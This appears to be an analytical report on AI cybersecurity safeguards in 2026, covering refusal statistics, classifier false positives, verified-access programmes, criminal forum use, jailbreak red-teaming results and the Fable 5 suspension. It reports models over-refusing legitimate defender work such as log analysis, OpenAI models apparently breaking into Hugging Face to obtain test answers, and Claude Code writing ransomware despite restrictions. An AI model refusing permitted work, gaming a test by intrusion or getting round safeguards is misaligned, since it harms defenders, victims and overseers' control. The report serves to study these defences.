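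OpenAI lets ordinary users learn about security, debug code and look for vulnerabilities themselves with the model's help. It reserves large automated searches and chained exploits for people with trusted access. When it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI still blocked credential theft, stealth techniques and malware deployment, even for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber later allowed more. In one of the company's examples, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused to provide the full code of a Mac tool that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts Chrome's cookies, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the same request.

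### How often the models answer

OpenAI published that example in August with the results of an internal test. The test measures how often a model will respond to requests for advanced attack work, such as building exploit chains, getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Every model ran at the highest reasoning level available to the public. A completed request did not necessarily produce a working exploit.

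With Daybreak Blue access, which removes the classifiers, Sol still completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests, so its trained refusals alone stopped nearly all of them. The classifiers matter much more for a security team's everyday work than for these advanced requests, as the figures for Sol in OpenAI's August post and the Astra system card show.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol with normal safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue |
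|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% |
| Red-team work | 8% | 66% |
| Advanced attack requests | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Astra's results follow the same pattern. In OpenAI's tests, Blue access raised its completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for red-team work. Even with Blue access, it fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests. Ordinary Blue customers cannot yet use this configuration.

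A defender who wants to confirm that a reported flaw is real will usually need a proof of concept. For defenders without verified access, Sol with normal safeguards provided one in only about 5% of cases. Blue access solves most of that problem.

Sol with Blue access may still write advanced exploits despite the 2.0% figure, since it did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of ExploitBench. The results probably differ because the benchmark is a contained exercise, while the advanced requests included tools for breaking into real products. If so, refusals depend on how a task is presented as well as how much skill it takes.

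### Why most blocks can fall on honest users

Even an accurate classifier will mostly block honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose 0.1% of 1,000,000 security requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. All three percentages are illustrative assumptions.

There are 1,000 malicious requests, and the classifier stops 950 of them. There are 999,000 honest requests, and it blocks 19,980 of those. The share of blocks that are right is

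950/(950 + 19,980) ≈ 4.5%

or about 1 in 22. Catching every malicious request would improve this only to 1 in 21. Reducing the wrong blocks from 2% to 0.2% of honest requests would make about one block in three correct.

A second check, such as the slower model in OpenAI's system, can help in the same way. Suppose it releases 90% of the honest requests that the classifier flagged and mistakenly releases 5% of the malicious ones. About 2,000 honest requests and 900 malicious ones would remain blocked, so again nearly a third of the blocked requests would be malicious. The second check costs little to run because it reads only a small part of the traffic.

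The classifier can be worth using even if most of its blocks are wrong. With the original assumptions, it blocks about 21 honest requests for each malicious one. If each wrong block takes ten minutes of the user's time, honest users lose about three and a half hours in total for every malicious request stopped. That is well worth it if the block prevents a break-in at a hospital, but not if the attacker can get the same answer from another model a minute later.

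Banning a user requires stronger evidence than blocking a single request. If every request in the example came from a different person, banning people after one block would remove 21 honest users for each malicious one. OpenAI looks for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, but still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". A professional who studies malware may also send a long series of alarming requests.

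Published averages do not show this concentration. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed its classifiers sending fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions to the older model. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took this to be a false-positive rate of about 5%, and reported significantly more wrong blocks in testing. The figure appears to be the share of all sessions sent to the older model, rightly or wrongly. If security work made up 4% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt every one of those sessions and the overall figure could still be below 5%.

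### When defenders sound like attackers

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied refusals where they could be confident that the users were honest. They collected 2,390 prompts from student teams defending live systems against professional attackers in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. They tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. A program searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, and the researchers also counted evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals.

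The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with rates ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained any of 11 words the researchers associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and 11.2% of prompts that did not. The refusal rate was highest for system hardening (43.8%), which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack, followed by malware analysis (34.3%) and vulnerability assessment (22.7%). The models refused none of the requests to analyse logs.

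The models refused 21.8% of prompts from students who mentioned that they were on the defending team or had permission, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something alarming, which could also have raised the refusal rate. To check this, the researchers had the prompts rewritten to remove the claim but keep the same technical request, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

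Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models associate claims of authorisation with bypass attempts, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers. They consider the models' response a failure and want future models to take authorisation into account. But anyone can type a claim of authorisation, and a model that accepted it would give attackers the same help as defenders. It is better to establish authorisation outside the conversation, as the verification programmes are meant to do.

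Avoiding certain words may not help much either. When the researchers predicted refusals from the words and claims of permission alone, they scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.83 when they used a numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning. Refusals also clustered by subject, so a defender who works on an affected subject will run into them repeatedly.

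The study's percentages are probably too high. On a sample of 200 answers, the program classified 50% as refusals, while human reviewers classified 35% that way. The highest rate, 50% for prompts with both an attack word and a claim of permission, must come from few cases, because the published rates imply that only about one prompt in 20 contained an attack word. The study also tested old models, and developers have since rebuilt their safeguards.

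The underlying problem remains despite those changes. The practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US found that Fable 5 often switched to the older model at the mention of CVEs. These are the catalogue entries for publicly known vulnerabilities, and defenders discuss them every day.

### Researchers' complaints and the Hugging Face incident

Safeguards that wrongly block honest work can still fail to stop the worst requests, though the evidence here is one security researcher's test from April 2026. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that a common code-management tool runs automatically. A filter blocked the question. Helton applied to the Cyber Verification Program and was approved a few days later. The approval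 came with a warning that it did not cover work such as writing ransomware, but Claude Code then wrote ransomware anyway.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Refusals can also hinder the people who measure how dangerous a model is. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, could not finish its cybersecurity benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive tasks.

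The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent system entered through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that the attackers were OpenAI's models, which were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face did not know who the attackers were when it began to investigate.

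Hugging Face's security team had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyze. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and exploit payloads. The disclosure does not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is correct, the blocks were false positives by Anthropic's standard, since Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign uses.

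Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers because the commercial models had refused to do the work. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. With AI, the team finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. A company without the staff or hardware to run such a model might have had to do the work by hand while an attacker could still be in its systems.

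In an interview with Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from this that proprietary American models are dangerous to rely on during an attack, because "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". The company's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in that view. But in its own disclosure, Hugging Face said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own systems before an incident.

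Verified access might have helped if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand, since even a two-day review is a long wait during a break-in. The case is good evidence that filters can fail defenders when speed matters most, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Price as friction

Price slows misuse without requiring a judgement about the request. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens (the fragments it writes). A job using 40 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens would cost $2,000, about the average cost of a Windows exploit chain in Anthropic's n-day experiments.

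An attacker also pays for failures. If an attempt costs $500 and one in four succeeds, each working exploit costs $2,000 on average. That may deter someone who is only curious, but it will hardly deter a criminal group that expects to earn $100,000 from the exploit. An attacker using a stolen account pays nothing. Price separates people by how much money they have or expect to make, which is a poor guide to whether they mean harm. A volunteer who maintains free software may earn nothing from it to pay for a search.

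Verification does not remove this cost. Anthropic's programme is free to join but requires a paid plan or a billing account. According to Anthropic, approved users on its Pro plan have to buy extra credits to use Mythos models. Users on the more expensive Max and Ultra plans can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models combined, after which they have to buy credits or switch to another model. A bug hunter working alone can therefore pass the identity check but be unable to afford a long search.

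### What the developers offer in return

Both companies acknowledge that their safeguards interrupt honest work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model would create more friction than the company ultimately intended. Its checks could pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some long-running agent tasks and some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A separate monitor watches for actions the user did not authorise. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

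Anthropic argues that it had to accept more wrong blocks to release Fable 5 to the public at all and let people use its other abilities, such as ordinary programming. This argument is reasonable if the alternative is to keep the whole model restricted. Most users lose little when a classifier is too cautious about exploits. The harm falls mainly on security workers, who are also best placed to use the model for defence.

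For them the main remedy is verification, and OpenAI's figures suggest it works well for tasks such as confirming a vulnerability. It is less reliable for people who need help quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Approved users can still be refused while Anthropic adjusts its filters. Some organisations may not qualify because of the country they operate in, and Anthropic is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

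Correcting mistakes is also slow. In July, Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and provided a form for reporting wrong decisions and unjustified blocks. The seven-day wait before reapplying may not matter to a researcher planning a project, but a company under attack needs an answer the same day.

Both companies give some organisations usage credits and subsidised access, which reduce what those organisations pay but do not change what the filters block. A maintainer with free credits may still be unable to test whether a reported flaw is real until a separate application for verified access succeeds.

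## Do these obstacles slow less skilled attackers?

If refusals, account checks and prices slow any attackers, they should most slow those who expect little profit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) starts from a simple economic model in which nobody launches an attack that costs more than it is likely to earn. Suppose a beginner expects a scheme to bring in $300 and take $100 worth of time and money. If safeguards add another $250 in costs, the beginner would expect to lose $50 and, under this model, would not attack.

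Murphy and Stone argue that attackers have so far lacked skilled people, not targets. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They also think the threat of prosecution deters some people who would otherwise profit from an attack. Safeguards on a capable model are partly meant to preserve that shortage of skill.

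### Deterrence, detection and added cost

Deterrence means someone never tries, or gives up early. If it works, beginners should lose interest and attacks should eventually decline. The developer can learn little about it from its own records, because a would-be criminal who leaves after one refusal looks much like a student who leaves out of annoyance.

Detection means the developer notices the misuse and bans the user or tells the police. It leaves a record of bans and arrests and creates a market for replacement accounts.

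Attackers who persist despite these obstacles spend longer looking for bypasses, pay someone else for access or settle for a worse model. Evidence of these effects therefore comes from access prices, attackers' complaints and the models they choose.

Banning accounts also raises an attacker's costs, and faster bans raise them much more. Suppose an attacker spends $5 per attempt, succeeds once in 100 attempts, and pays $50 for each replacement account. Each success costs $500 without bans, $550 if the developer bans each account after 100 attempts, and $1,500 if the developer bans it after five. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why slow detection does little to stop someone who attacks on a large scale.

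### What forum members say

The best evidence about beginners comes from the forums where they swap tools and advice. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of cybercrime forums and collected 97,895 AI-related threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later extended the collection to July 2026, increasing it to 175,290 threads, and read a further sample of 575.

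Forum members found the safeguards a nuisance. They had some early success bypassing mainstream chatbots, but from late 2024 they struggled to find methods that worked. Most of these methods lasted between a few days and a week, so members had to keep looking for new ones. Many reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had lighter safeguards. Others shared bypasses for models that run offline. These bypasses keep working because nobody updates the model, but the offline models were slower, much less capable and demanding to run.

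Members also traded chatbot accounts and asked for help with evading bans, which suggests that detection hinders them too. In 2026 the researchers saw more scams, usually by people pretending to resell access to Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that did this. Its customers thought they were buying cheap access to Claude, but they got a different model, and the seller's software stole their login details. Beginners who turn to the black market to avoid safeguards may therefore be scammed by other criminals.

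Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to hold back large-scale misuse, even when they are fairly easy to get around. But beginners might have made little use of the models anyway. If refusals were the main obstacle, "dark AI" services such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as having no restrictions, should have helped them a great deal. The researchers found many people asking for free access but no significant evidence of beginners using the services successfully.

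Most crime on these forums relies on ready-made scripts, and someone who can buy a working script has little reason to ask a chatbot for one. The members who gained most from AI could already program, so they knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes. When one member explained how to disguise malware with DeepSeek's help, another joked that malware like this would make threat analysts' jobs easy.

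A strong model without safeguards might help beginners more than the failed dark AI services did. The apparent developers of one service admitted that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download and far weaker than today's models. The forums are good evidence that safeguards slow people down, but weaker evidence that this has prevented crime.

Open trade in unrestricted models also appears to have been small. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched Hack Forums, XSS.is and BreachForums for the names of known uncensored models and collected 16,106 listings. After filtering and manual checks, only 32 were found to concern such models. Twenty promoted applications built on them, and in the other 12, skilled users explained how to set up a private model. The search would have missed sellers who did not say which model they used, and a single good guide can help many beginners.

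Selling a service spreads a skill in the same way. In 2023, one forum member charged $1 per picture to make fake nude images of real women with AI. The customers didn't need to know how to get around a safeguard because the seller had done it for them. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time to see how well safeguards work, since a rising price would indicate that the seller's job was getting harder.

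The Hughes study used forums that anyone can join, so it does not cover invitation-only groups or people who keep a successful method to themselves. The researchers respond that methods that work usually lead to a trade in tools and guides. They found no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model.

### What the developers catch

OpenAI and Anthropic learn about attackers from the accounts they investigate and ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks the company had disrupted since February 2024 for activities including hacking, scams and propaganda campaigns. OpenAI found that attackers used its models to speed up familiar methods, and saw no evidence that the models had given them new offensive abilities.

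That finding is less reassuring about beginners than it sounds, because a method familiar to experts may be new to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. Even unoriginal ransomware would have given this person an ability they had probably lacked.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. The researchers scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

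Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score, at 0.28, and accounted for about 8% of its variation. In the second half of the year, more users with low or moderate skill asked for help during live attacks as well as with preparation. Claude was evidently still of some use to them despite its safeguards.

These figures do not measure how many other people the safeguards stopped. Anthropic can ban only the accounts it notices, and Guru and colleagues chose these 832 because they knew enough about what the users had done. The data therefore leave out people who gave up after a refusal, escaped notice, or moved to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, so one developer may see only part of an operation. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain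 some of the increase in high scores. The score measures how worrying the misuse was, so a high score does not mean an attack succeeded.

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, goes further and says that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One example is a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

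The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys. These gave the hacktivist free use of the model and hid the attacks among the activity of the keys' real owners, which weakened both price and detection as obstacles. But the hacktivist may not have been a beginner, having built a custom program to find exposed keys and switch between them. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable rather than typical.

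In all the cyber cases in the report, attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The stronger restrictions on those models may have worked, but the less capable models may have been good enough for attackers, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Fable 5 had also been on general release for only part of the summer.

### Pirated copies of a vetted tool

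Attack tools that predate capable AI have a longer record. Security testers use Cobalt Strike, a program developed in 2012, to imitate an intruder on a client's network. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers, much as AI developers vet applicants for their less restricted models. Criminals got around the vetting by downloading pirated copies from illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

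Microsoft estimates that hackers used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. Hackers also used one in the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system.

In April 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group began legal and technical action to remove pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, as Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains. By 2025, the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80%, according to Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*. The partners had seized more than 200 domains. On average, they took down a copy within a week of finding it in the United States and within two weeks worldwide. A police operation in 2024 reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took 593 offline.

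Vetting did little about copies that had already leaked. Pursuing those copies seems to have worked better, but the campaign began 11 years after the tool was developed. The 80% figure comes from Fortra and covers only the copies that investigators could see. Attacks may have fallen by less if criminals hid their copies better or switched to other tools.

Anthropic and OpenAI can shut off a stolen account as soon as they notice it, because their models run on their own computers. A pirated copy of Cobalt Strike is harder to control, since it works until someone finds it and gets it taken down. Downloadable models are harder still, because an attacker can use one to develop an exploit on a private machine that investigators never see.

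### Warnings and takedowns in the attack-for-hire market

The clearest evidence that friction can reduce attacks comes from attack-for-hire services, because researchers could count the attacks. These websites, also called booters, flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. A customer typically pays $10 to $20 a month and needs almost no skill. The police believe many customers are minors, and many wrongly think that using a booter is legal.

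*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) compared weekly attack numbers from 2016 to 2019 with the trend expected for the season. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a later and larger police campaign. The table shows how attacks worldwide changed after each action.

| Action | Change in attacks | Duration | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | Down 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
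| Police take down Webstresser, a large booter, April 2018 | Down 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and three operators face arrest, December 2018 | Down 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | Little change | None clear | Vu and colleagues |

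Operators brought back more than half of the sites seized in December 2022, typically within a day, but the new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Many customers apparently did not find the new site or no longer felt safe using it.

Many customers also seem to have found it too much trouble to switch payment methods. Collier and colleagues cite a study of a booter called vDOS, where only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The others may have moved to a competitor instead of giving up attacks.

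Warnings also had an effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The two countries' figures had followed similar patterns before, so the advertisements are a likely explanation. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but Vu and colleagues report that its effect disappeared soon after it ended.

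Booter customers resemble the least committed users of AI models, so these results suggest that modest obstacles can deter many such users if someone maintains them. A refusal, like a search advertisement, reaches people when they ask for help, and a developer can keep it in place for as long as it sells the model. The forum studies and threat reports include no comparable count of attacks, so they don't show whether refusals work as well.

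The comparison is weaker for people who seek exploits for profit. Booters have to attract the public, and many small ones depend on the infrastructure of a few large ones, so police can disrupt much of the market at once. Collier and colleagues say in their conference slides that it is unusual for interventions to work this well. Someone looking for an exploit can try several rival models and may have much more to gain than a teenager who wants to knock an opponent out of an online game.

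### Could a beginner use an exploit anyway?

A model's refusal to write an exploit would not delay beginners at all if they could do nothing with a working one. An attacker who has delivered an exploit still has to move from the first machine to the one holding valuable data, then turn that data into money. Guru and colleagues found that only 54 of the 832 banned accounts had used Claude to move between machines inside a network in the year to March 2026.

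Some attackers now leave most of these later steps to AI agents. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to carry out operations on victims' networks. Its September 2026 report covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. The suspected affiliates gave agents a general goal, such as finding the valuable data on a network, and let them write and run scripts until they achieved it. Anthropic says the people directing the agents often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from.

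One of these operations collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of the work. In another, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Attackers can also download free software, such as PentAGI, that organises agents for this kind of work.

AI agents do not have to be especially good at hacking. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that an attacker who can cheaply try thousands of targets needs only a few successes to profit.

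People still had to choose the targets and make money from what they stole, which can be hard for beginners. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues often saw forum members announce a finished AI-assisted project and then complain that they could not earn anything from it. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates already had ways to sell stolen data and extort their victims, so their success does not show that a newcomer could do the same.

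Most of these affiliates' break-ins began with stolen credentials. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password may not need an exploit, so a model that refuses to write one would not slow them down. Safeguards that detect a break-in in progress are more likely to help. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic is expanding its classifiers to detect the techniques that the highest-risk users asked for, such as collecting passwords from machines they had already broken into.

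## Do these measures hold against determined attackers?

A state agency or an organised criminal group can pay skilled people to look for a way past a developer's safeguards. It can also try several ways at once, so the safeguards delay it only until the first one works.

### The routes open to a well-resourced group

An attacker's most direct route is to bypass the safeguards on a public model, which requires only an ordinary account. Closing the account leaves the bypass working, so the developer also has to find and fix it.

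A group that wants a less restricted version of a model has to pass as an approved user. It can apply under a false identity, use a real person's identity, or place someone inside a company that already has access. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives with little technical skill were using Claude to hold engineering jobs at large American companies. Anthropic relies partly on employers' background checks for Red Team Access, so an impostor who has fooled an employer has already passed part of the vetting.

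Stealing or buying an account may be faster. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties used stolen API keys for a month, and an approved security tester's account would be more valuable to an attacker. OpenAI lists compromised accounts of trusted users and approved users who go beyond their permitted work as threats to GPT-6 Astra. Hardware keys and approved networks make a stolen password less useful, but they help much less if an attacker controls an approved tester's computer or if the tester is the attacker. In those cases, the developer has to detect the misuse from the account's activity.

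An attacker can also take over an AI tool that already runs inside the victim's network, which requires no account with the developer. If the tool uses a commercial model, its requests come from a genuine customer and concern that customer's own systems, so they may look like ordinary work.

Stealing the model itself would be the most serious breach, because the thief could run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts access to them.

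### What expert testers have found

Governments and developers have experts attack the safeguards to find weaknesses before criminals do. The experts look mainly for universal bypasses, which work on many forbidden requests without having to be redesigned for each one.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing up to late 2025, says the institute found a universal bypass for every system it tested. The time this took varied widely. For one leading system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness. For another, released six months later, an expert had to spend more than seven hours developing a new bypass.

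Both of those tests concerned biological misuse, which developers had guarded against most heavily. The institute often found safeguards in other areas much easier to bypass. It also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to bypasses, so a developer can't expect a more capable model to be safer without extra work on its defences.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic's testers found no universal bypass of a new defence in over 1,700 hours. A month later, the UK institute developed a stronger automated attack method. In April, the institute found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

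| Target | Tested by | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading system, biology | UK AI Security Institute | Universal bypass in 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Leading system released six months later, biology | UK AI Security Institute | Universal bypass in more than 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| Anthropic's new defence, January 2026 | Anthropic's testers | No universal bypass in over 1,700 hours | CNAS |
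| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Universal bypass within 6 hours | CNAS |
| Claude Fable 5, before its June release | UK AI Security Institute | Bypass for single exchanges within hours, extended to multi-step agent work within days | CNAS |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private firms | No bypass that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Further bypasses that gave help with exploits, since addressed | OpenAI |

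The Fable 5 result seems to conflict with Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which says that no tester had found a universal bypass in thousands of hours. CNAS takes its account from Anthropic's own documentation for the model, so the bypass it describes was probably not universal. A bypass can work throughout a long task and still unlock only some kinds of cyber work, which could be enough for an attacker who needs only those kinds of help.

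For Astra, the private firms could see which of OpenAI's checks had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users cannot. OpenAI's own testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, and one part of their automated search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. OpenAI found bypasses and the firms did not, possibly because its testers had these advantages, which an outside attacker would lack. A clean result from outside testers therefore does not prove that there are no bypasses.

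Models' trained refusals have improved too. OpenAI switched off the classifiers and tested several models on cybersecurity prompts written to defeat earlier models. GPT-5.5 refused 57% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 59% and Astra 91.5%. Part of the increase could be because the prompts targeted older models' weaknesses, although half of them came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training.

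Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, a persistent attacker could succeed. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average. At Sol's rate, the average would be two or three. Twelve attempts might take an expert an afternoon. But real attempts are not independent, and on the public product the attacker would also have to get past the classifiers without losing the account.

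Bypassing a model's safeguards may make its answers less accurate. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites research by Nikolić and colleagues (2025) in which bypassed models lost up to 92% of their accuracy on reasoning tasks. A loss that large would ruin most exploit work, which depends on long chains of correct steps. But the UK institute's universal bypasses produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so a skilled attacker may avoid this loss.

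### From hours of effort to days of delay

Seven hours is one working day for an expert. Even 1,700 hours, roughly a year's full-time work for one person, would take a team of ten about a month. A state has enough skilled people for either. The testers' hours are only a rough guide to how long an attacker would need. Testers often have privileged access and don't have to hide, but a state can assign more people and keep going after the test would have ended.

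The attacker may have to repeat the search whenever the developer fixes a bypass. If finding one takes *s* days and it then works for *L* days, the attacker has access for this share of the time:

L/(s + L)

Suppose an attacker needs two days to find each new bypass. A bypass that lasts two weeks gives the attacker access about 88% of the time, and one that lasts a day gives access a third of the time. If better safeguards lengthen the search to 20 days and the developer still fixes each bypass within a day, the share falls to about 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why detecting bypasses quickly matters as much to the developer as making them hard to find.

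Anthropic and OpenAI both handle newly reported bypasses around the clock. A state that has found one will not report it, so the companies also have to spot it in their records of how people use the models. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days for this reason, and acknowledged that it would lose some customer goodwill by doing so.

Even a bypass that is fixed quickly may give attackers enough time to write an exploit. In Anthropic's n-day experiments, Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. A group that wants one exploit of that kind could finish within a day and would still have it after the bypass was fixed. Repeated interruptions would hinder a group much more if it wanted a steady supply of exploits for hundreds of targets.

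The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards with known weaknesses can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". If experts take days to develop a bypass and keep it to themselves, it does not help beginners on open forums. The buffer therefore mainly delays less skilled attackers, which gives defenders time to prepare for them.

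### The June 2026 directive

A dispute over Fable 5 in June showed how hard it is to judge a bypass quickly. Anthropic released the model to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker soon claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic said it was not a real bypass.

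Amazon researchers had found a different method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, write code demonstrating an exploit. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly shared the findings with Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed the matter with US officials. CNAS adds that Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and take the model offline.

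On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. CNAS says this was the first time the government had used export control powers to restrict an AI model.

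Anthropic objected the same day. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Officials took the finding more seriously, and the administration said it came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

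More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Google, Adobe and Zoom, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told the outlet that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the suspension left them less time to prepare.

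Anthropic responded by training a classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* notes that the government attached conditions, such as reporting malicious activity.

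The public had no access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. If Anthropic's tests were right, this delayed attackers little or not at all, because they could have got the same results from GPT-5.5 or several other models throughout. Vetted defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

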